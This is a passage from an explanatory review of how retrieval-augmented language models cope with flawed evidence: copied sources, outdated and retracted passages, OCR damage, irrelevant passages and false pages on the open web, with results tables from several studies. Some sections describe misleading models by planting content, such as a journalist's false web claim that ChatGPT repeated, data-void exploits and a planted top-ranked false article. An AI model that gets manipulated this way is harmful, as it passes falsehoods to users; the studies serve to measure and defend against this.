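A real search can return documents with several of these problems at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions with a mixture of correct, false and irrelevant documents. One question asks when Michael Jordan was born. Some documents give 1963, for the basketball player, and one gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. An altered document gives 1998. A response counts as correct only if it includes both true years and leaves out the false one.

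With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%. The scoring is strict, so many failures may be omissions rather than false statements.

Wang and colleagues then tested Llama on 200 questions, each with two correct answers, and varied the documents it was given. When they increased the number of documents supporting one correct answer from one to three and left the other with one, accuracy fell by up to 8%, which they attribute to the model leaving out the answer with less support. In a separate test, they gave each correct answer one document and added up to three documents that supported the same false answer. Accuracy fell by 46%. Llama was therefore much worse at rejecting a false answer that several documents supported than at keeping a correct answer with little support.

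### Three copies of one false source

Counting passages is a poor way to settle a conflict if some are copies. In an invented example, a user asks when a bridge opened. A news agency wrongly reports 1931, and three newspapers reprint its story. The city's records and the diary of an engineer who worked on the bridge both give 1932. A count of passages favors 1931 by three to two, but treating the three reprints as one source favors 1932 by two to one.

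Suppose that the two years are equally likely beforehand and that any independent source gives the right one 80% of the time. Each source then multiplies the odds in favour of its year by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Treating all five passages as independent gives

$$\frac{P(1931)}{P(1932)} = \frac{4^3}{4^2} = 4,$$

which is an 80% probability for the wrong year. Counting the three copies as one source gives

$$\frac{P(1931)}{P(1932)} = \frac{4^1}{4^2} = \frac{1}{4},$$

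so the probability of the wrong year falls to 20%. The retriever can make matters worse if the copies crowd out the two passages that give 1932.

Different publishers may rely on the same evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts sources as independent only if their evidence was gathered separately, such as through different interviews, measurements or datasets. Two reporters who cover the same event separately count as two sources, but two newspapers that reprint the same press release count as one.

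Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the copies in a labelled sample were agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The true share of copies is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles were only about 28% of the collection and many copies would have had their match in the rest.

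To find out whether models treat copies as confirmation, the researchers wrote reports of 80 false claims about invented people and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. They then asked four models whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
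| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three reports in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The two small models accepted far more claims after reading copies, and telling them that the copies had one source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim from a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which was not statistically significant, and it accepted none of the claims when told that the copies had one source. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, and anyone with a language model can reword one report three times. Software that looks for similar text would not catch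 this. The researchers' detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten.

With ten copies, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 50%, both fewer than with three. The prompts contained no report that contradicted the claim, so the experiment does not show how these models would decide the date of the bridge. The experiment by Schuster and colleagues is closer to that case because it included a claim that contradicted the repeated one.

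### How much harm the false passages add

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) varied the share of false passages given to two models. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Without any passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then answered again with three passages, zero to three of them false. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama 3.1 wrote the false ones. The table shows how many of its originally correct answers each model lost. The counts for GPT-4o were calculated from the percentages.

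| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% (28 of 74) | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% (31 of 74) | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% (34 of 74) | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% (42 of 74) | 56.3% |

GPT-4o lost 37.8% of its correct answers even when none of the passages was false. Three false passages raised the loss to 56.8% (last row), an increase of only 19 percentage points, or 14 questions. A single false passage raised it by three questions.

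The loss without false passages probably has the same cause as other wrong answers based on relevant but insufficient text. Yigit-Sert searched Wikipedia with each question and its correct answer, then used the highest-ranked passages without checking by hand that they supported the answer.

The study's confidence scores support the same conclusion. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each response from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.607 points higher on average with three false passages than with none. Given the limits of the scale, the 28 wrong answers without false passages averaged at most 0.39, so at least 17 of them were hedged. The 42 wrong answers with three false passages averaged at least 1.607, so at least 34 of them were not hedged.

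Wrong answers without hedging therefore rose from at most 11 to at least 34 of the 74 questions, an increase of at least 31 percentage points. By this measure, the 19 points understate the harm. In one example, the response gave the number of neurons in the human brain as about 86 billion without passages and about 97 billion with two or three false passages.

The sample is so small that one question changes GPT-4o's result by 1.4 percentage points, so the differences between zero, one and two false passages could be due to chance. Both models also date from 2024.

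### Passages that used to be true

An outdated passage was true when written but is no longer true. A 2016 article that names Pedro Pablo Kuczynski as president of Peru is outdated if the question is who holds the office now, but it is still correct if the question is who held it in 2016.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a large test of such passages from monthly copies of Wikipedia. They compared the copies from June to November 2024 and used a small language model to pick out edits that changed a fact rather than just the wording. A larger model turned each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. The test has 96,124 questions and a corpus of 219,463 documents that includes both old and new versions of the articles.

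The researchers tested three models on 10,000 of the questions. Every prompt included the current date, the date each document was last modified, and an instruction to prioritize the most current information. The table compares prompts that had one current passage and two irrelevant ones with prompts that also had one outdated passage. Figures are percentages, and in the remaining cases the model gave no definite answer.

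| Model | Without outdated passage: correct | Without outdated passage: wrong | With outdated passage: correct | With outdated passage: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 4.3 | 80.8 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 4.9 | 68.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2 | 4.1 | 53.7 | 19.9 |

Adding one outdated passage to the prompt at least tripled the rate of wrong answers in every model, even though the prompt also contained the current passage and both had dates. Irrelevant passages did much less harm. Increasing their number from two to six lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by less than half a point.

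The order of the passages had a large effect, but the better order depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.0% of the questions correctly with the newest passage first, compared with 74.4% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the oldest first, at 61.7%, compared with 40.8% with the newest first. A developer who sorts passages by date therefore has to test which order suits the model.

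Part of the difficulty was judging which passage was current. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.2% of the questions correctly when it could identify both the current and the outdated passage, and 24.7% when it could identify neither. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may read dates better. Outdated passages may also be harder to spot in this test than in ordinary searches, because they are earlier versions of the same article and differ from the current ones by only a few words. Old pages on the web often come from different authors and contain other signs of their age.

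### Why similarity search ignores dates

An outdated passage matches a question about as well as a current one. "Pedro Pablo Kuczynski is the president of Peru" and "Martín Vizcarra is the president of Peru" are about equally close to the question "Who is the president of Peru?" The question contains no date, and many systems store a document's date separately from its text, so the encoder never processes it.

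Ouyang and colleagues measured this with a search engine based on BM25. Its top five results included a document with the current answer for 87.1% of the questions and one with the outdated answer for 88.4%, so at least 75% of the questions had both. Neural retrievers did not solve the problem. BGE-M3 found more current passages than BGE-Base, an older retriever, but it also found more outdated ones.

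A simple remedy is to prefer newer documents. The researchers tried this by lowering each document's score according to its age.

| Search method | Current answer in top five | Outdated answer in top five |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| BM25 with lower scores for older documents | 70.2% | 49.5% |

The change removed the outdated answer from the top five for about 39 in every 100 questions, but it also removed the current answer for about 17. This is probably because the rule favours anything recent, so a new document on a related subject can outrank an older one that contains the answer. Losing the current answer is harmful because the models often gave confident wrong answers when they received only the outdated version, and did so less often when they received neither.

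A document's date is also an unreliable guide to the age of its facts. Correcting a spelling mistake gives a page a new modification date but leaves an old population figure in place. Khatri and colleagues found that removing every date from the search results did not significantly change how well models recognised conflicts caused by outdated information. They suggest that models rely on the text, including phrases such as "former" or "as of". The models' task was to name the cause of a conflict, so dates might still help a model choose the right answer.

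Preferring the newest passage can also be wrong in principle. A dispute over a contract signed in 2019 may depend on the law as it stood that year, even if parliament has since replaced it. Someone who runs an old version of a program needs the manual for that version, because the latest manual may describe commands that the old version lacks. In both cases, the system has to match the passage to the relevant period or version.

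Retracted research is a different problem, because a retracted finding may never have been true. A journal may announce the retraction in a separate notice and leave the paper's text unchanged. If the corpus contains the paper but not the notice, nothing in the retrieved passage shows that the paper was retracted. If it contains both, a question about the finding may match the paper much better than a short notice that gives only the title and the reason for the retraction. Ranking by date would then help only if the retriever found the notice.

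## Damaged and irrelevant text

A passage can make an answer worse even if its author made no mistake and its facts are current. Software may have garbled the text while adding it to the corpus, or the text may be intact but irrelevant to the question.

### How a scanned table loses its meaning

Many documents exist only as scans or PDF files. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns each page image into text, which a splitter cuts into passages for the index. Each step uses only the previous step's output, so an early error stays in the index until someone processes the page again.

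In an invented example, an annual report has a table headed "Revenue by region, € million", with columns for 2022 and 2023. The row for the South gives 207 and 191. A user asks what the South's revenue was in 2023.

| Fault | Text in the corpus | Effect on retrieval | Effect on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR drops a digit | "South 207 19" | None, because the question does not contain the figure | The reader answers €19 million |
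| OCR misreads a heading | "2O23", with a letter O | BM25 cannot match the year, so other pages may rank higher | A capable reader can probably repair the heading |
| The splitter cuts the table above the South row | "South 207 191", without a title or headings | The passage shares one word with the question and probably ranks low | The reader cannot tell what the figures measure or which is for 2023 |

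A digit missing from a table is the hardest fault to catch, because the retriever finds the table just as easily and the reader model in effect receives a false passage.

Scattered errors usually harm retrieval less than they harm reading. Suppose that OCR misreads 1% of characters independently. A 600-character passage contains six errors on average, but most of its words are intact and can still match the question. A three-digit figure is misread only 3% of the time, but when it is, no other word in the passage can replace it.

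### OHRBench

OCR programs also make errors larger than single characters, such as merging two columns or skipping a chart. In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test called OHRBench from 8,561 pages of textbooks, contracts, financial reports, newspapers and other documents. Expert annotators corrected a machine-made transcript of every page. GPT-4o then wrote questions from the corrected text, and the researchers kept 8,498, excluding any that a model could answer without retrieval.

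They compared the corrected text with the output of six OCR tools. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that processes images as well as text, performed best overall. In the table, the retrieval score measures how much of the evidence appears in the retrieved text. The reading score measures the overlap between the answer and the reference when the reader receives the right page. The last two columns give the same overlap for the whole system when it uses two retrieved passages. All scores are averages over two retrievers and two small readers.

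| Where the answer was | Retrieval: corrected | Retrieval: OCR | Reading: corrected | Reading: OCR | Whole system: corrected | Whole system: OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 81.2 | 74.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| Tables | 69.6 | 59.8 | 46.0 | 42.1 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| Formulas | 74.8 | 59.7 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| Charts | 70.3 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 27.0 | 32.9 | 19.0 |
| Paragraphs split across columns or pages | 9.8 | 5.3 | 28.2 | 11.6 | 18.7 | 8.8 |
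| All questions | 70.0 | 59.2 | 43.9 | 37.5 | 36.1 | 31.1 |

Retrieval and reading each lost about 15% of their score, and the whole system lost 14%. If the two stages had failed independently, the combined loss would have been closer to 28%. This comparison is rough because the scores use different scales, but it suggests that the losses overlap. The reader often could not have used the pages that were too damaged for the retriever to find.

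Scores fell the most on chart questions. MinerU, a tool that handles layout, text and tables in separate steps, cannot read charts, and the whole-system score on chart questions fell from 32.9 to 9.3 with its output. This damage amounts to a coverage gap, because the chart's data never enter the corpus. But MinerU did much better than Qwen on split paragraphs, scoring 17.8 against 8.8, because it joins them by fixed rules.

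The usual measure of OCR quality is edit distance, the number of character changes needed to correct the output. It did not reliably predict how well a system would work. MinerU's output was closer to the corrected text than that of Marker, a similar tool, but MinerU had the lower retrieval score (50.1 against 56.6).

Zhang and colleagues also separated two types of damage. *Semantic noise* changes what the text means, as the lost digit does. To produce it, they added watermarks, distortions and other realistic defects to the page images and ran OCR again. *Formatting noise* leaves the meaning intact but adds stray spaces and commands for bold type, or switches between ways of writing a table. They produced it by editing the corrected text.

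Severe semantic noise cut the scores of most retrievers and readers by nearly half. Formatting noise had little effect on scores for questions about plain text, but for tables, formulas and charts it lowered retrieval scores by up to 12.7% and reading scores by up to 9.1%.

A larger reader model helped more against formatting noise than against semantic noise. Qwen2-72B answered correctly more often than Qwen2-7B by 9.4 percentage points with severe formatting noise, but by only 3.5 points with severe semantic noise. This is probably because a better model can ignore stray markup but cannot recover a missing digit.

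Even the choice of table format involves a trade-off. Retrievers did worse with tables in HTML, the markup language of web pages, while readers did worse with tables in Markdown, a simpler format that cannot represent a heading spanning several columns.

These losses may be larger than those in an ordinary corpus, because the researchers chose documents that are hard for OCR and removed questions that the readers could answer from parametric knowledge. Newer OCR tools may also make fewer errors.

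Small character errors also significantly reduced answer accuracy in a multilingual test cited by *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025). Typing errors in the question lower scores, according to *QE-RAG* (2025), although correcting the question first recovers some of the loss. Changes in style alone can also lower scores. In *Out of Style* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B lost 11% of its score on Natural Questions and 16% on PopQA when researchers rewrote the questions to change their formality.

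### Splitting documents and filling the prompt

Splitting text into pieces can remove an answer from the corpus even when the text has no errors. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) reports 56 runs of a small pipeline on the same 500 questions, with a corpus of 20,958 paragraphs. The splitter cut each paragraph into pieces of equal length, and a filter discarded any leftover piece of about 20 tokens or fewer. With 80-token pieces, 23 of the 500 questions lost their answer before any search, compared with three when the pieces were 140 tokens long.

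Such filters can help, as one did with MassiveDS, but a length filter cannot tell a useless fragment from the last sentence of a paragraph. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap might save some of these answers, but Muthyam did not test this.

The number of retrieved passages also affected the score. The table gives averages over all passage lengths.

| Passages retrieved | Source paragraph found | Answer in the prompt | Exact match | Average prompt length (tokens) |
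|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 470 |

Retrieval improved with every added passage, but exact match fell when the prompt included more than three. Muthyam suggests that the extra text overloaded the reader model, FLAN-T5-base, or that the system cut off part of the prompt. The second explanation seems at least as likely. FLAN-T5-base is a small model that received at most 512 tokens, and the question came after the passages, so cutting an overlong prompt at the end would remove the question.

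The results for individual settings are also too erratic for distraction alone to explain. With 140-token passages, exact match was 26.0% for four passages and 45.4% for five. A model that accepts longer prompts might not show the decline.

### Random passages and near misses

A passage that lacks the answer may be a *near miss*, on a related subject, or *random*, with no connection to the question. If someone asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse, a near miss might describe the horse of Joséphine, his first wife. This example comes from *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), which calls a near miss a distracting document.

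They gave several models 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with its gold passage and additional passages of one of the two kinds. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, in percent, when the gold passage came last, next to the question.

| Passages added | Near misses | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
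| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Adding one near miss lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, but adding one random passage lowered it by 7.8, so more than half of the first drop may come from adding any passage at all. The gap widened with more passages, and with ten, accuracy was 18.6 points lower for near misses than for random text.

Better retrieval did not solve the problem. The researchers tried ADORE, a retriever trained to distinguish relevant passages from similar but irrelevant ones. The passages it ranked highly that did not contain the answer were even more harmful, and a single one reduced accuracy to 40.7%.

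One question was who owned the *Millennium Falcon*, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. According to the gold passage, Solo won it from Lando Calrissian. Llama 2 answered "Han Solo" when given only this passage, and again when the prompt also included two near-miss passages about the ship. It answered correctly when passages about a novelist and the Android operating system replaced the near misses.

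The best-known result comes from a more realistic test, in which the prompt contained whatever the retriever found. With four retrieved passages, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of the questions correctly. Adding 15 random passages raised this to 25.3%. Reddit posts and strings of random words worked at least as well as random Wikipedia passages. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the extra text might keep the model's attention from narrowing too much, but they had no firm explanation.

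Random text did not help in every case. Llama 2 did much worse when the random text came between the gold passage and the question. Falcon lost accuracy whenever random text accompanied the gold passage, but gained accuracy when random text accompanied ordinary search results.

### Whether the gain survives on newer models

The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain one, and the system stopped every response after 15 tokens. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original results, then changed the set-up to use each model's normal chat format, allow up to 100 tokens, and drop both the length instruction and the "NO-RES" option. The table shows accuracy in percent with the gold passage next to the question.

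| Model | Original prompt: gold alone | Original prompt: with 14 random passages | Revised set-up: gold alone | Revised set-up: with 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised set-up, random passages slightly lowered every model's accuracy. The wording of the instruction made a large difference for Llama 2. With the chat format and 100 tokens but the original instruction, 12 random passages raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 72.6%.

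Llama 3's large gain under the original prompt was an artefact. When the model was given only the gold passage, 73.6% of its responses were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by part of the instruction. Adding random passages made this failure less common. Other responses stopped before the answer, or gave "NO-RES" although the answer was in the passage. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that random text had seemed helpful because the restrictive prompt lowered scores when no random text was added.

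In the one remaining exception, Qwen2.5's accuracy with a differently worded instruction rose from 76.1% to 78.4% when the prompt included 14 random passages. None of the other four models improved in that comparison.

The evidence against the 35% gain is indirect, because all the tests on newer models started from the gold passage. The researchers repeated the more realistic test only with Llama 2 and the original prompt, and the gain appeared again. That test had the same restrictions, which may well explain the gain. The newer models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier.

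The replication confirmed the harm from near misses only on Llama 2 and MPT, another older model, again with the original prompt. But other studies also suggest that near misses are harmful. For example, Joren and colleagues found that models answer wrongly more often when related text is insufficient to answer the question.

Random text does more damage when it replaces useful passages. Muthyam replaced each retrieved passage with a random one at a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. As the probability rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions with the source paragraph still in the retriever's output fell from 71.1% to 56.1%, and exact match fell from 42.1% to 33.9%. The ratio of exact match to that share stayed between 58% and 60%, so the missing evidence can explain the whole decline. Exact match varied little across repeated runs at 20%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.4 points.

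### A theory of noisy retrieval

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, offer a mathematical account of why extra passages eventually stop helping. They treat each retrieved passage as a worked example, consisting of an input and its answer, from which the model has to infer the answer to a new question:

$$x_i = x_q + r_i, \qquad y_i = x_i^{\top}\beta + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_i^2)$$

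Here *x*_q is the question, represented by *d* numbers, and *x*ᵢ is the input of the *i*-th retrieved example, which differs from the question by *r*ᵢ. The vector β describes the true relation between inputs and answers. The example's answer *y*ᵢ follows that relation apart from a random error εᵢ with variance σᵢ².

If less relevant examples have larger errors, each further example contributes less and can eventually make the prediction worse. Suppose that the error variance grows with rank as *i* to the power *q*. Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, give the resulting ceiling on the number of useful examples as

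$$n^{*} = \Theta\!\left(d^{\,1/(2q)}\right)$$

The symbol Θ means that the formula shows how the ceiling grows but not its exact value, so a developer cannot use it to calculate exactly how many passages to retrieve. Retrieval should stop sooner when quality falls faster with rank. If *d* becomes 100 times larger, for example, the ceiling rises tenfold when *q* is 1 but only about threefold when *q* is 2.

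A simpler calculation shows where such a ceiling can come from. Suppose ten sources estimate the same number, with error variances of 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100. Their plain average has a variance of 3.85, which is higher than the first source's variance of 1. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance lowers the variance of the combined estimate to about 0.65, and with these weights, adding a source never makes the estimate worse.

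Lad and Hao reach a similar conclusion for a related model, in which the retrieved examples serve as training data. When a simplified attention layer weights all examples equally, its error grows without limit as examples accumulate, even if retrieval is perfect. A standard regression on the same examples keeps improving, and weighting by reliability stabilised the attention layer in their simulations. They therefore attribute the instability to equal weighting rather than to noisy retrieval. Whether a trained attention layer learns to weight examples by reliability is still an open question.

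Both analyses assume a linear relation between question and answer, which is far from how a language model processes prose. Guo and colleagues, however, compared their theory with real models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They report that the first few retrieved examples behaved as if equally noisy, while later ones became noisier.

The theory fits near misses poorly. It assumes that examples closer to the question are at least as reliable as distant ones and that their errors cancel out on average. But in the experiments with Llama 2, the passages most similar to the question did more harm than random ones. A near miss about the colour of Joséphine's horse also points to one particular wrong answer about Napoleon's, so its error is not random noise that would average out.

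## The open web as the corpus

When a chatbot searches the web, its corpus is every page its search engine has indexed. Most of the experiments described so far used a fixed corpus whose contents the researchers could list and change. Nobody controls the web in this way, and anyone can add a page, true or false. Language models write much of the new text. A developer can block particular sites but cannot check the rest.

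The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that built-in web search was not enough to make chatbots good fact-checkers, and that high-quality, curated evidence was the key to better results.

The web also changes daily, so a fake page can replace a genuine one as the best match for a question within a month. After Russell & Bromley stopped operating as an independent retailer, scammers built convincing copies of its website. According to Android Authority, cloned shops then began to appear in ChatGPT's shopping results.

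On the web, the search engine's ranking determines which falsehoods reach the reader model. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles, some of them false, on invented subjects. Models could search and open articles almost without limit. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 18.2% when one more false article was placed at the top of the first search results. That article was written for the topic of the question, so the drop reflects both the article's position and how well it matched the question.

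Comparing a live system's answer with the pages it cites helps show whether an error came from the corpus or the reader model. If a cited page contains the falsehood, the error began in the corpus, even if a more careful model would have rejected it. If the cited page gives different information, the reader model probably introduced the error.

### Propaganda narratives

In August 2026, the US radio network NPR published a test of how chatbots and search engines handle foreign propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one about the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia shelled in June. Accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so the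 question was why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot caught the false premise.

NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines and collected 180 chatbot answers, 120 first pages of search results and 62 AI summaries from the top of those pages. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the narrative, and a search page failed if its relevant links offered only false information.

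The chatbots failed in 12 of 180 answers (7%) and the search pages in 18 of 120 (15%). Both scoring rules were lenient, since a search page could pass with one accurate link below several false ones, and a chatbot could pass without debunking the narrative. The chatbots debunked it in about three quarters of their answers, and roughly 33 of the rest still passed. With only 30 narratives, a single difficult one could account for half of the chatbots' failures.

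The AI summaries debunked most of the narratives but failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and was mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. DuckDuckGo's results fell in between.

Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the responses marked as failures still gave useful context and links. Microsoft replied that its AI responses are grounded in search results and encouraged users to check the sources. Grounding doesn't protect users when the search results are false.

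The chatbots failed 7% of the time, far less often than models in laboratory tests, several of which almost always followed a lone false sentence. One likely reason is that a web search on a well-known falsehood also finds pages correcting it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that chatbots can also find corrections written in other languages, which someone searching in English might miss.

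At least one error in the test began with a false source. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. The video was an error in the corpus, and the model added another by treating it as genuine. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard's 2025 audit had already found chatbots sometimes confusing established publications with Russian imitations.

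### Before and after a fact check

Publishing a fact check adds a correction to the corpus, so asking the same question before and after publication can help locate a fault. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims.

Before a fact check of a false claim appears, the web may contain no correction, so a wrong answer may result from the missing correction as well as from the false pages. If a model still repeats the claim once the fact check is online, either the search did not return the correction or the model received it but did not use it, and the answer alone does not show which happened.

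Full Fact's findings are compatible with NPR's. NPR counted how often chatbots failed on a fixed set of questions, and even a low failure rate leaves many errors for a fact-checker to find. Full Fact also asked about AI-generated images, and a text search may find little about them.

Other research suggests that fact checks help models reject false claims. Abu-Fadel describes a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, who tested models on false narratives with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. The fact checks may not have caused the difference, because fact-checkers may choose claims that are more prominent or easier to disprove. The researchers also found signs that corrections can enter a model's training data and influence its later answers,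 so the model may not need to retrieve them.

### Claims that the cited pages do not support

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results that NPR tested, reach 2.5 billion users a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 to check whether these summaries match their sources (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

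The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 short claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. People who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% | |
| The cited pages support it in less specific terms | 4.4% | |
| The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024 (one page gives 2023) |
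| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Most of these unsupported claims (87%) are reader faults, because the summary doesn't match its sources. In the Artemis example, the cited pages were right and the model changed what they stated. Only the 1.4% with conflicting pages point to a fault in the corpus.

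Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources and the accuracy with which overviews represented them were largely independent, so better sources would not stop overviews from misrepresenting them. The first page of search results is also not a reliable guide to what the model used, because 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear there.

Some of the apparent reader faults come from the study's method. The researchers could not read social media and video pages, which an overview may have cited for the claim being checked. If those pages supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. For weather searches, Google showed live figures, and the pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. This is the main reason only 48% of claims about climate and weather counted as supported, compared with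 95% of claims about health.

A claim also counts as supported when the overview accurately repeats a false page, so the study doesn't estimate how often false pages lead Google's model to make false claims. An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, AXS may well have sold Coachella tickets even though none of the cited pages mentioned it.

An earlier study, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the headline, publisher, date and web address of 200 news articles from excerpts. To make the articles easy to find, the researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. The tools often gave incorrect or speculative answers instead of declining, and they invented links. However, some of the publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, so an article that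 Google could find may have been missing from a tool's own corpus.

In 2025, 22 public broadcasters reviewed more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news, and sourcing was also the most common problem there. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 31% of the answers had a significant sourcing problem and 20% had a factual inaccuracy.

### Fake shops

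For shopping questions, the false source may be the website that the chatbot recommends. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including where to buy them and which regional websites they have. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's included a risky site, meaning one that impersonated a real retailer, revived a defunct one or sold imitations.

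Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of such answers. Listing a risky site without comment can also do harm, because a shopper who asked where to buy something may follow the link.

The fake shops are faults in the corpus, but the reader model can limit the damage by leaving them out or warning about them. Gemini's rate could be lower because its search returned fewer fake shops or because its model rejected more of them.

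Smaller brands were the most likely to lose their place to scam sites, and questions about regional websites seemed to produce more risky answers than other questions. A small brand may have few genuine pages to compete with a fake one. It may have no regional website, so a fake one could be the closest match to the question.

### Topics with a single source

The problem is most severe when only one page addresses a question. Landymore describes how a BBC journalist falsely claimed to be a renowned hot-dog-eating champion and got ChatGPT to repeat the claim to other users. Nobody had a reason to publish a page denying it, so a search for corrections would have found nothing. ChatGPT also probably had no information about the journalist's eating record that could have cast doubt on the claim.

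Researchers call a topic with little coverage a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found that a single web page can mislead models on such topics. Rejecting every claim with only one source would exclude many true ones, such as the opening hours of a village museum. The paper makes a similar point about niche, minority and emerging views, and suggests that telling these apart from deliberate disinformation may ultimately require human judgement.

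Newer models may be better at noticing that a claim has no independent support. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave nine models simulated search results that listed an invented company among five real competitors. Six models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two recommended it less often or with caveats. Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently left it out and said it could not verify the company. Since every model's results included the invented company, the differences came from the reader models.

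### Why outside tests cannot locate every fault

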